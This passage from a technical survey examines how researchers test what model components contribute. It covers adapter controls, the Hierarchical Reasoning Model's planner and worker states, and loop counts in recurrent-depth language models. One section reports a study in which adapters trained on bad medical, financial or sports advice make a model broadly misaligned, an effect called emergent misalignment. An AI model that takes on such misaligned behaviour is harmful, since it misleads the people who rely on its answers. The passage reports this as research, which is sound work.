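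The irrelevant adapter is a more informative control than the random update. A random update can have the same norm as a trained one and still disturb the model much less, so its failure doesn't rule out that any trained adapter would help. The irrelevant adapter shows that part of the benefit comes from having some trained adapter present. It also weakened the desirable trait, and Riché and colleagues suspect that the model learned to show both traits only when that adapter was attached. The rest of the benefit depends on training the adapter on the right trait, but doesn't seem to depend on using the right text, since an inoculation adapter trained on the same questions as the mixed data did no better than one trained on a different collection.

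### Swapping the document behind an adapter

Some adapters are meant to hold a particular text, which allows a more exact substitution. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLIK, a network that reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter in one pass. A frozen language model then answers questions about the document with only the adapter attached. A good score could mean that the adapter holds the document, or that it makes the model better at answering questions in general.

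Zhong and colleagues tested whether adapters give general help by asking questions with an adapter made from an unrelated document. Accuracy was 17.5%, slightly below the 18.4% that the model scored with no adapter, so the adapter gave no general help. They also made pairs of documents that differed in one invented fact and asked the same question about both. Other tests used documents that described fictional people and places or contradicted something well known.

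| Test | No document | CLIK adapter | Document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked with an unrelated document: correct | 18.4% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| One invented fact: correct for its own document | 0.4% | 72.5% | 93.8% |
| One invented fact: correct for both documents of a pair | 0.0% | 56.3% | 88.6% |
| Fictional people and places: correct | 1.3% | 67.4% | 91.4% |
| Document contradicts a known fact: answer follows the document | 0.0% | 56.1% | 84.7% |

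When the two documents of a pair differed, the model gave the other document's value only 0.5% of the time. These adapters clearly convey the contents of their documents, though less reliably than placing the documents in the prompt does. When a document contradicted information the model had already learned, 32.4% of answers matched the earlier information.

Most of the numbers in a CLIK adapter are much the same for every document. Zhong and colleagues built a version that shares those numbers across documents and generates 1.47 million per document instead of 21.2 million. This change lowered the score only from 46.3 to 44.2 on SQuAD, a test whose answers appear directly in a passage. The loss was larger on questions that required combining several facts.

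### A robot that did as well without its adapter

An adapter can also change what a model does without adding a detectable benefit. In *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026), a vision-language model guided a simulated robot arm towards a cube. A teacher version could look up lessons and pictures from its earlier attempts. Tu trained four LoRA adapters on the teacher's behaviour, hoping to move the benefit of that memory into the weights. Tu registered the main predictions and tests before training.

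Without the memory buffer, the adapters succeeded in 15 to 26 attempts out of 100. Attaching the buffer to the adapter that scored 15 raised its score to 49. Tu then registered another prediction, that the base model with the buffer but no adapter would do worse, but it scored almost the same, at 48.

The difference was −1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.6 to +12.6. The adapter could therefore add as much as 14.6 points, or it could lower the score. Tu describes its contribution as undetected, "not a demonstrated zero". An unpaired test would need about 400 attempts per condition to detect a true difference of 10 points 80% of the time. The other three adapters scored 53 to 55 with the buffer, and their small leads over the base model are also well within the range expected from chance.

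Without memory, the teacher's first move had an average offset, and all four adapters learned to correct roughly 3 cm of it. But they applied much the same correction in every attempt. With the buffer attached, the correction varied more and tracked what each situation needed. Tu treats this analysis as exploratory, but it resembles the finding of Gröger and colleagues that much of an adapter's effect is a constant push. A constant push is enough to select a skill the model already has, but it is much less useful when the right move depends on where the cube is.

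### Why size is a poor guide

An update close enough to zero has no effect, but above that, size is a poor guide to usefulness. In the audit by Aharon and colleagues, the maths adapter had the largest norm of the four that passed, 16.6. It raised the score on its own maths benchmark by 1 point, less than the standard error of 1.6, and lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7. The smallest, a general language adapter with a norm of 1.07, raised the score on a test of truthfulness by 2.6 points, although that could also be chance.

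The size of one part of an adapter is no easier to interpret. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) examined three adapters trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. These adapters also make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. To find a "persona" that might explain this effect, Nadaf had the original model read identical answers after prompts that described the writer as either reckless or careful. The differences in the model's internal states gave a small set of directions. Nadaf then split each adapter's update into the part that writes along these directions and the rest.

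The persona part made up about 0.3% of the update's squared norm. Removing it did not selectively reduce broad misalignment. Where removal had a clear effect, it reduced the narrow bad advice more than the broad misalignment. As a control, Nadaf removed a random part of equal size. This also shifted the measure of broad misalignment in two of the three models, so the control was not as neutral as intended, and removing even a part this small can't be assumed to be harmless. Nadaf measured these effects using the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, and did not have the models write new answers for this test.

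The persona may still matter despite the failed edit. When Nadaf blocked closely related directions in the model's internal states throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Blocking the related directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed more than misalignment. According to Nadaf, the edit failed because the directions in which a model represents a persona are not the ones through which the adapter's weights produce it. The edit's size is consistent with this explanation, since it used 12 of 5,120 directions, and 12 random ones would hold about 0.2% of an evenly spread update.

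## The planner and worker modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

An adapter sits on a base model that already works, so researchers can switch it off and see what it added. When components train from random weights together with the rest of a network, there is no working base model to compare against. The two modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) are a well-studied example of such components. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented a network of 27 million weights that solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. The network learns each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples and outputs the solved grid without writing out any reasoning.

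The design borrows from the brain, where some areas work more slowly than others. A high-level module does the slow, abstract planning and a low-level module does the fast, detailed work. Each is a four-layer transformer with its own state, which has one vector for every cell of the grid. With x for the encoded puzzle, z_L for the low-level state and z_H for the high-level state, step i computes

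z_L(i) = f_L(z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x)

z_H(i) = f_H(z_H(i−1), z_L(i)) if i is a multiple of T; otherwise z_H(i) = z_H(i−1)

The low-level state is therefore updated T times for each update of the high-level state. After N of these cycles, an output layer computes the answer from the high-level state, z_H, alone. In the published model, T and N are both 2, so there are four low-level updates and two high-level ones.

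An outer loop repeats all of this up to 16 times. Each repetition, called a segment, starts from the final states of the previous one. During training, a loss is computed on the model's answer after every segment, a method called deep supervision. The gradient does not flow back into earlier segments. A small extra output, the halting signal, estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. The reward for stopping is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the model normally stops when the estimate for stopping is higher.

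### The claim for the hierarchy

Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle too early, after which further steps barely change their state. Wang and colleagues argue that updating two modules at different speeds prevents this. The low-level state settles temporarily, then the high-level state changes and gives it a new problem to work on. They call this hierarchical convergence. The high-level module directs the overall strategy, and the low-level module carries out the search or refinement each stage needs.

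HRM solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of large mazes. It also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that involves working out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A transformer of the same size scored 0%, 0% and 21%. But HRM had the hierarchy and the adaptive outer loop, and the transformer had neither, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

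As further evidence, Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions each state uses, with the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances of the state along its principal directions. A state that varies equally in k directions, and in no others, has a ratio of k. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level one. In an untrained copy the two were nearly equal, at 41 and 42. The mouse cortex shows a similar difference between higher and lower areas. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and there is a duller explanation for it: the output layer reads only the high-level state, which therefore has to hold a different solution for every puzzle.

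### Where the ARC-AGI score comes from

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, compared with a claimed 41% on public ones. The two sets differ somewhat in difficulty, and ARC Prize considers the drop on the high side of normal. A model that had only overfitted the public tasks might have scored 10% or less on the hidden ones.

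ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training pipeline, including the outer loop. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. The two were level with a single segment. HRM led with more segments, but its lead shrank as the number grew. HRM used more compute, which may explain part of its lead, and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. The extra compute and the lack of tuning both favour HRM, so the hierarchy probably contributes less than 5 points here.

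The outer loop made a much larger difference. Going from one segment to two, which allows one refinement of the answer, added 13 points. Going from one refinement to eight doubled the score. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) quotes two comparisons from the analysis. Recursion between the modules raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%, while deep supervision across segments raised it from 19% to 39%.

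Even the loop doesn't work quite as its description suggests, because much of its benefit on ARC-AGI comes from using it during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 segments and another with only one, then allowed each a single segment to answer, so neither could refine its answer. The first model scored more than 15 points higher. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, make a comparison with diffusion models that may explain this. These image generators learn to recover a clean picture from versions with different amounts of noise. HRM similarly learns to reach the solution from its own half-finished states, and with enough practice it may need few steps.

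HRM's usual training set for ARC-AGI has 960 tasks, including the 400 used to evaluate it, with their example pairs but not their test answers. In another experiment, ARC Prize trained HRM on those 400 alone, and it still scored 31%. When HRM answers, it receives the test grid and an identifier for the task but no example pairs, so its weights must already contain the rule for that identifier. HRM therefore does most of the work of finding the rule during training, before the high-level module could begin any planning.

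### Models trained without the hierarchy

Ge and colleagues removed the high-level module and doubled the low-level one to eight layers, leaving a plain transformer inside the outer loop. This model did as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The comparison partly settles the question of compute, since the model without the hierarchy used less of it.

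In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) made a similar comparison on Sudoku. A transformer that updated a single state 16 times solved 51.4% of 500 puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while one that made a single pass solved almost none. The 51.4% comes from the best of four training checkpoints on those same puzzles, and the next checkpoint solved only 32.6%. The tie with HRM is therefore only approximate, but the gap between looping and making a single pass is far too large for the choice of checkpoint to explain.

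Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces both modules with one two-layer network and has about 7 million weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, lists TRM as the winner of its first-place paper award. TRM scored 87.4% on the hard Sudokus, where HRM had scored 55.0%, and 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1. The Sudoku version uses no attention and solved none of the mazes, but a version with attention solved 85.3% of them.

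TRM drops the idea of a planner and a worker but keeps two states. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets the high-level state as the current answer and the low-level state as scratch work. The network updates the scratch work six times, then uses it to revise the answer. A single network can do both jobs because it can distinguish them by their inputs, which include the puzzle x only when it updates the scratch work.

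These changes to TRM show what each part of the design was worth on Sudoku:

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| One network, two states | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| Two states, trained with HRM's shortened gradient | 56.5% |

Two states help here, though the version with one state still beats HRM. Performance drops by far the most when TRM goes back to HRM's way of computing gradients, which backpropagates through only the last update of each module. TRM normally backpropagates through all seven updates in its final cycle.

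Separate networks did worse in TRM, but they also doubled the number of weights, which may have caused overfitting with so few training puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev et al., 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of weights. Sharing was better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separation was slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic. So separate modules aren't harmful in general, but they aren't the source of the gains either.

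Details of training had much larger effects. In one arithmetic experiment, Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied only which updates the gradient passed through. Two settings with the same number of these updates scored 17.9% and 71.2% on answers outside the training range. These were single runs, but a gap that large suggests that comparing two architectures could be misleading if the training method also changes.

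### A halting signal that matters in training

The halting signal was supposed to let HRM run for more segments on harder puzzles. Ge and colleagues point out that the released code uses the signal during training but ignores it during evaluation, when the model nearly always runs for the maximum number of segments. When they used the signal to decide when to stop, the model did no better than when it ran for the maximum.

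During training, the halting signal decides when to move on to a new puzzle. On Sudoku, the model spends fewer than two segments on each puzzle on average, instead of 16, so it trains on many more puzzles in the same time. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed early stopping from TRM, accuracy on new puzzles dropped significantly. ARC Prize found a difference of only a few points on ARC-AGI. The signal has no function in the published evaluations, and in training it works more like a data scheduler than a measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

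### Disabling each state in the trained model

Rodrigues and Kang tested how much the trained HRM uses its hierarchy, working with the models that Wang and colleagues had released. They altered one state at a time by replacing it with zeros, freezing it at an early value, or swapping in the state from a different puzzle. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of Sudoku cells with the right digit (normally about 80%) and the share of maze answers with a valid path (normally about 92%).

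| Change | Sudoku, high-level state | Sudoku, low-level state | Mazes, high-level state | Mazes, low-level state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeros in the last segment only | −26.0 | loss under 1 | −38.5 | loss of 4.5 at most |
| Frozen from early on | −9.1 | about 0 | little change | little change |
| Another puzzle's state, fifth segment | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
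| Another puzzle's state, last segment | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | loss of 43 to 56 |

Zeroing either state throughout reduces performance on Sudoku by exactly the same amount, but the other tests show that the two states have different roles. The high-level state holds the solution as it develops. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced it with the high-level state from another puzzle, the answer shifted towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the given digits. The model also needs the low-level state, but filling it with old content or content from another puzzle makes little difference. This state seems to be working space that the model refills as it goes.

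The results of zeroing are also hard to interpret because zeroing the high-level state in the last segment alone does more damage than zeroing it in all 16. If zeroing only removed information, doing it in all 16 segments should be at least as damaging. Perhaps zeroing only the last segment pairs a well-developed low-level state with a blank high-level one, a combination that never occurred in training.

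On mazes, which state matters more depends on the test. Zeroing the high-level state does more harm than zeroing the low-level state, but swapping in another maze's content does more harm in the low-level state. The low-level swap does more harm even in the last segment, the only one where the high-level swap does much harm. This is probably because the model can rebuild a blank low-level state from the maze, which is an input to every low-level update, whereas a route through another maze gives it wrong information. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the route on mazes, while the high-level state carries the solution on Sudoku. The maze and Sudoku models have the same architecture and module labels, but they were trained separately and ended up with different divisions of labour.

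Freezing has little effect on mazes because most of the improvement happens early. The share of valid paths rises from 25% after the first segment to 89% after the second, then levels off at about 93%.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes on both states. Probes on either state were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a digit broke the rule for its row, column or box, and probes for valid paths in mazes were 92% to 96% accurate. Deleting the directions that the probes had found did no more harm than deleting random ones, so the probe results don't establish that HRM solves Sudoku by keeping track of broken rules. But each deletion removes only one of 512 dimensions, so the model may hold the same information elsewhere and use it from there. In a broader search, they split the state into a large set of features. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points,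 and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4.

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how far a disturbance at one cell spreads across the grid. In both HRM and TRM, on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, disturbances in the high-level state stayed at least as local as those in the low-level state, although a planner would be expected to work on a wider scale than a worker. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of the high-level state as a draft answer, filled in cell by cell. It is weaker evidence that the high-level state is not a planner, because the study measured spread within each state, not one state's influence on the other.

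### Needed by the model, but not responsible for the gain

The trained HRM needs both of its states, but models trained without the hierarchy do about as well. As with the invented retriever, a model trained without a part can learn to compensate for its absence. HRM may learn to rely on keeping its draft answer in one state and its scratch work in the other, while a model with a single state learns to keep both in that state.

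On Sudoku, ablating the high-level module suggests that it contributes far more than a comparison with a model that lacks it does. A recurrent transformer with no such module reaches 81.4% cell accuracy, almost the same as HRM's 81.8%. Yet zeroing HRM's high-level state in every segment lowers its accuracy to 62.5%, roughly the 61.9% that a transformer with no loop achieves. The ablation alone would therefore suggest that the high-level module accounts for everything HRM gains from its 16 segments.

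The model clearly uses its high-level state, since substituting a state from the wrong Sudoku makes the answer wrong. It would be a mistake to conclude otherwise from the retrained models. For anyone who wants to monitor or edit this model, that dependence matters more than whether another architecture could have done without the state. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the hierarchy is useful for interpretability, because researchers can change its two states separately.

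On Sudoku, the high-level module is best described as repurposed. The model depends on it because the answer takes shape there, but there is little sign that it directs a strategy for the other module to carry out.

### Refining or guessing

Most of the credit for HRM's performance goes to the outer loop, whose designed function is to improve an answer step by step. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined whether it does so. They began with an assumption behind HRM's shortened gradient, that once the model has found the solution its state stops changing. If F is one whole segment, z the combined state and θ the weights, the solution is then a fixed point, z* = F(z*, x), and

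∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ ≈ ∂F/∂θ

where J is the derivative of F with respect to z at the fixed point. The approximation drops J, and so lets training ignore all earlier segments.

On the hard Sudokus, HRM kept a solution once it found one, but on very easy puzzles, with a single row or cell left blank, it kept the solution only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it never solved a puzzle with one empty cell. HRM had trained only on hard puzzles, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly complete grid unchanged. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

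Ren and Liu then followed the error from segment to segment. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as one would expect of gradual refinement. On a single puzzle, it usually drops a little, stays flat for many segments, and then either drops abruptly to zero or never reaches it. During the flat stretch, the state often hovers around a false fixed point, a wrong solution that breaks few of the puzzle's rules and that the model has trouble leaving. If the state starts close to the true solution, the model reaches it in one or two segments.

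They conclude that HRM guesses, and that extra segments mostly give it more chances to reach the right state. If so, more varied attempts should help. Running each puzzle with its digits relabelled in nine different ways and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting over ten checkpoints from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining these methods with the easier training puzzles raised accuracy to 96.9%. The votes counted only runs in which the halting signal had indicated that the model should stop, so this signal, which was not used in the original evaluation, carries useful information about whether an answer is right.

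Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as refining its solution iteratively. Part of their evidence is that freezing the high-level state does less harm the later it happens. But this too is an average over many puzzles, and it would look much the same if each puzzle jumped to its solution at a different time. The single-puzzle curves are better evidence, and they suggest that the answer doesn't improve steadily, although the state could still be making progress that doesn't appear in the output until the end. Guessing can also be part of a methodical approach to Sudoku. The conventional solver that Wang and colleagues used to grade these puzzles needed an average of 22 guesses for each, but solvers of that kind keep track of which guesses have failed. Ren and Liu found no sign that HRM searches so systematically.

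## Extra loops in recurrent-depth language models

Most of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's gains came from its outer loop. Some language models, called looped transformers or recurrent-depth models, also reuse a block of layers before predicting each word. Each extra loop is designed to carry the model's reasoning further.

Huginn, the 3.5-billion-weight model that Geiping and colleagues built, has three parts. A prelude P turns the input text x into vectors e. A core R then updates a state s, which starts as random noise. After r loops, a coda C turns the state into probabilities p for the next word:

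e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The core receives e again in every loop, which keeps the repeated updates stable. In training, Huginn ran for a random number of loops, 32 on average, and the gradient passed back through only the last eight. The random counts prepare the model to run more loops at test time, when a user wants more reasoning. Geiping and colleagues report that extra loops improve the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks, "sometimes dramatically", up to the computing load of a 50-billion-weight model.

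*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduces the Ouro models, which use four loops. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and match models with up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. The paper attributes this to better use of knowledge, since looping did not increase how much knowledge the models could store.

Looping can improve an architecture's performance even if extra loops at test time don't help. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) gives evidence that looping improves performance. It compares four-layer models trained with 1 to 12 loops and finds that accuracy grows with the logarithm of total depth. On simple reasoning tasks, the slope was 1.19 times as steep as when the extra depth came from new layers with their own weights. But the paper trained a separate model for each number of loops, so the results don't show what happens when a trained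 model runs extra loops at test time.

### Accuracy against loop count

The simplest test is to run one trained model with different numbers of loops. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with Huginn in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, using the school maths problems of GSM8K and instructing the model to answer without writing any steps. Accuracy rose from 3.11% with four loops to 4.93% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. When Huginn could write out its reasoning, it scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under more flexible marking. On this benchmark, extra loops improved accuracy much less than written steps did, although they may still help the model write better steps.

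Extra loops do extend reasoning on some tasks that repeat one operation. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented facts and on questions that chain them. "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", for example, takes two hops, from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. After training on chains of up to 12 hops, a model trained with six loops could answer 14-hop questions when run for more loops at test time, and one trained with eight loops reached 19 hops. Without the extra loops, the models struggled with chains longer than those in training.

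Looping also helped the models combine facts that had never been chained together in training. A four-layer block used twice learned to answer two-hop questions of this kind, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer never did. Kohli and colleagues suggest that an ordinary transformer may store the second fact only in its early layers, which the computation has already passed by the time the model finds the first fact. A looped model goes through those layers again, so it could retrieve the second fact then.

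Too many loops hurt performance, an effect known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured by how much the correct answer outscored the highest-scoring wrong answer. At every chain length, this margin rose to a peak and then fell as the loops continued.

### Stopping early

Early-exit tests read out an answer after each loop and ask when the model could have stopped. Ouro makes this decision with a halting gate, a small trained output. If eₜ is the gate's probability of stopping at loop t, given that the model has not stopped already, then the overall probability of stopping there is

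qₜ = eₜ(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₜ₋₁)

The last loop gets whatever probability remains. The model stops once the running total of q passes a threshold.

The gate usually affects training as well. If ℓₜ is the loss on the answer after loop t, training minimises Σ qₜℓₜ plus a penalty for departing from a target distribution over loops. So a gate that favours the second loop trains the model to have a good answer by then. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated the gate's two roles using small models with up to six loops, on arithmetic problems modulo 23 with up to ten operations each.

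Some models were trained with a gate. Others had no gate and used fixed weights in place of qₜ, with most of the weight on the early loops. The models without a gate stopped looping once their confidence in the top answer was high enough. They reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.38 loops and 99% with 1.55. Under the same target distribution, models with a simple gate needed 2.80 loops to reach 95%, those with a more complex gate needed 3.58, and neither kind reached 98%.

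Either a poor gate or poor states for it to choose from could explain this. To find out which, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to their states. The new gates worked well on a model trained with fixed weights, but on a model trained with a gate they did no better than the original gate. Most of the trouble therefore came from the gate's effect on training. One gate-trained model solved only 76.1% of the problems even when it ran all six loops, so no stopping rule could have fixed it.

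Popescu and colleagues also compared Ouro's gates with simple rules based on confidence or on how much the state was still changing. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the chosen rule was more accurate than the gate in five, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Several of the accuracy differences were small. When they timed the smaller Ouro model on four benchmarks, the gate reduced the average from four loops to between 2.53 and 3.23, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The skipped loops therefore improved accuracy only slightly on these multiple-choice questions.

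A model can also seem to have settled when it hasn't. Geiping and colleagues proposed stopping when two successive loops give nearly the same probabilities. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped the multi-hop models too soon, because the probabilities sometimes barely changed between loops while the model's confidence was still low. The rule worked better when they also required high confidence.

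### Decoding the state after each loop

If Huginn reasons step by step in its loops, the result of an early step should be readable before the final answer. For 2 × 3 + 1, the model should arrive at 6 before 7. Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern by running Huginn for 16 loops on 67 such problems that it answered correctly. They decoded its states with the logit lens, which sends a state straight to the output layer, and the coda lens, which passes it through the coda first.

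The intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the decoded rankings during the first few loops, with the final result generally ahead. Around the sixth loop, the intermediate result moved ahead on most problems, which might mean the model was rechecking its answer. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but they don't rule one out.

The logit lens and the coda lens often decoded the same state differently. After the core's last layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers, and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". Failing to find a step with one lens is therefore weak evidence that the step is missing.

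Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found much clearer steps on the permutation traversal task. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. Every intermediate node is known, so Sesodia and colleagues could train a probe for each.

With a two-layer block and 16 loops, the model advanced about one hop per loop on eight-hop questions in two of three training runs. In those runs it finished by the 12th loop, and no further hops appeared in the remaining loops. In the third run, a probe could read the answer by the tenth loop but could never read hops two to seven. The probe may have missed those steps, or the model may have found another route. With an eight-layer block and four loops, the model made several hops per loop.

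At a learning rate of 0.001, a four-layer block looped eight times learned the task in all five runs, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer failed in all five. At a lower rate, the ordinary transformer succeeded in four runs. On four-hop questions, nothing beyond the starting node was readable in the ordinary transformer's first 25 layers, and then every hop became readable within a few layers. The loop seems to make a step-by-step solution easier to learn, though other solutions exist.

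Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. In Sesodia and colleagues' own models, the logit lens tracked every hop in only one run per loop budget, while trained probes did so in most runs on four-hop questions. Huginn was also trained with changing loop counts, whereas each of their models had a fixed number of loops and could adapt its pace to it. Their task also has one correct node at every step, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

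### Replacing the state in mid-computation

To check that the model uses these steps, Sesodia and colleagues also ran it on a second "donor" question about the same cycle but with a different starting node. Partway through the original question, they replaced the state at the answer position with the donor's, then ran the remaining loops. In two of three runs, a swap after the second loop was enough to make the model always give the donor's answer. In the third run, this took a swap after the sixth loop.

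If the state held only the current node, a donor from a different cycle should work as well, because the model would continue from that node along its own links. This happened in only one of five runs, so in most models the copied state probably holds something tied to the donor's cycle.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. Their transformer imitates a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time, changes its internal state and produces an output. The prompt contains the machine's full rule table, followed by 32 symbols. The transformer runs for 32 loops, and its answer for symbol k first becomes correct at loop k.

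Zhou and colleagues paired inputs that differed only within the first eight symbols. At loop 8, they copied only the vector at position 8 from one run into the other, and they used a simulator to predict the resulting answers. In each of ten models, all 24 remaining answers matched the simulator's predictions in all 237 pairs where the swap should have had an effect. This shows that the vector carries the computation forward. But many of the early answers had faded by loop 32, so decoding only the final state would not have revealed that the model had computed them.

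### Freezing a state once its answer appears

Some looped models decide separately for each word when to stop updating it, assuming that a word's state is finished once its answer has settled. Zhou and colleagues tested the earliest possible stopping point by saving each position's vector at the loop where its answer first became readable, then restoring that vector after every later loop. Without this freezing, one group of models kept 99.8% of its final answers at loop 64, but freezing the states reduced accuracy on the last symbol from 100% to 4.1%.

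The captured answers were correct, since accuracy did not fall when Zhou and colleagues stored them outside the model and left its states alone. Freezing the states two loops later restored accuracy to 99.8%, although models trained with another method needed a delay of four loops. Later positions depend on updates that earlier positions receive after their own answers appear, so a loop that seems to do nothing at one position can still do something that another position needs.

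A released maze-solving network, trained specifically to avoid overthinking, behaved the same way. It normally solved all 32 test mazes. When each pixel was frozen as soon as its answer arrived, the network solved none. Freezing each pixel two loops later let it solve 28, and four loops later, all 32. Zhou and colleagues don't know what the extra updates contribute. Their own transformer gets no explicit label for position or loop number, and its only built-in sign of order is that symbols can't attend to later ones. Its changing states may therefore also carry timing or order information that later positions use to locate earlier ones.

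### Why a late loop can look idle

When extra loops stop raising accuracy, the computation may already have finished. Researchers can test this by interfering with the updates before and after the answer stops changing. Park and Rusch (2026) did so in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* with FPRM, a looped network that solves puzzles and stops when its state settles. On Sudoku, the state can keep oscillating around the solution after the answer has stopped changing.

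Halving this flipping motion before the answer settled lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing the same amount of movement in a direction that didn't flip lowered it by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Halving the flipping after the answer had settled changed nothing.

Park and Rusch also built a solver, QRR, in which certain rotations of the state cannot affect the answer, and its stopping rule ignores them. On very hard Sudokus, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. Of the answers QRR stopped on, 99.9% were right, compared with 91.1% for FPRM. But QRR is a separately trained network, so this doesn't mean that FPRM had finished by step 27.

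Later updates may instead overwrite a good state. Average accuracy can hide this if newly solved problems replace lost ones, so the test is to save every problem's answer after each loop and look for right answers that turn wrong. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on the Tiny Recursive Model. The model solved 62.2% of very hard Sudokus after 18 outer updates but only 58.1% after 72. In a set of puzzles it had solved early, 19.7% were no longer solved 36 updates later.

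A low score after many loops doesn't prove that the computation failed, either. In the machine-imitation task, the accuracy of the models that passed the state-swapping test fell from 100% at loop 32 to 60.8% at loop 33 and 22.3% by loop 64.

Third, the state may still be changing in ways the readout can't show. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, retrained one of Kohli and colleagues' multi-hop models from scratch. After the right answer appeared, about 96% of the state's movement, measured by squared distance, only changed the state vector's length. The output layer rescales its input, so this movement had almost no effect on the answer. Reading the state through the output layer never revealed the intermediate steps of the chain, even on ten-hop questions the model answered correctly.

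A different decoder might find information in the state that the output layer misses. Testing whether the model uses that information requires editing or replacing the state and then running the later loops. If the answers change as predicted, the state held information that the model uses. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or the edit may have missed the relevant part of the state.

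### Training that makes late loops useful

Whether a model retains its answer through extra loops depends heavily on the training loss. The models of Zhou and colleagues that lost their answers had been trained with a loss on only the last symbol. Applying the loss to one randomly chosen symbol per example instead raised accuracy at loop 64 from 22.3% to 99.8%. With this change, the model had to keep early answers readable through all 32 loops used in training, and it continued to do so in later loops.

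Varying the number of loops during training also helped. Models trained on 32-symbol inputs with 32 to 40 loops scored 85.6% at loop 64, compared with 30.0% for models always trained with 36. Cutting off the gradient to earlier loops did not help. Only one of three models trained this way learned the task, and its accuracy had fallen to 26.6% by loop 96. All three models trained with the same loop counts and full gradients learned the task, and they kept 97.9% of their answers at loop 64. Huginn combines random loop counts with a shortened gradient, so we can't predict from these small models how well it should retain an answer.

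These changes mostly stop late loops from doing harm. Li and colleagues went further by changing the connection between loops. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces its state with each new output zₜ. Their version, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way towards it:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

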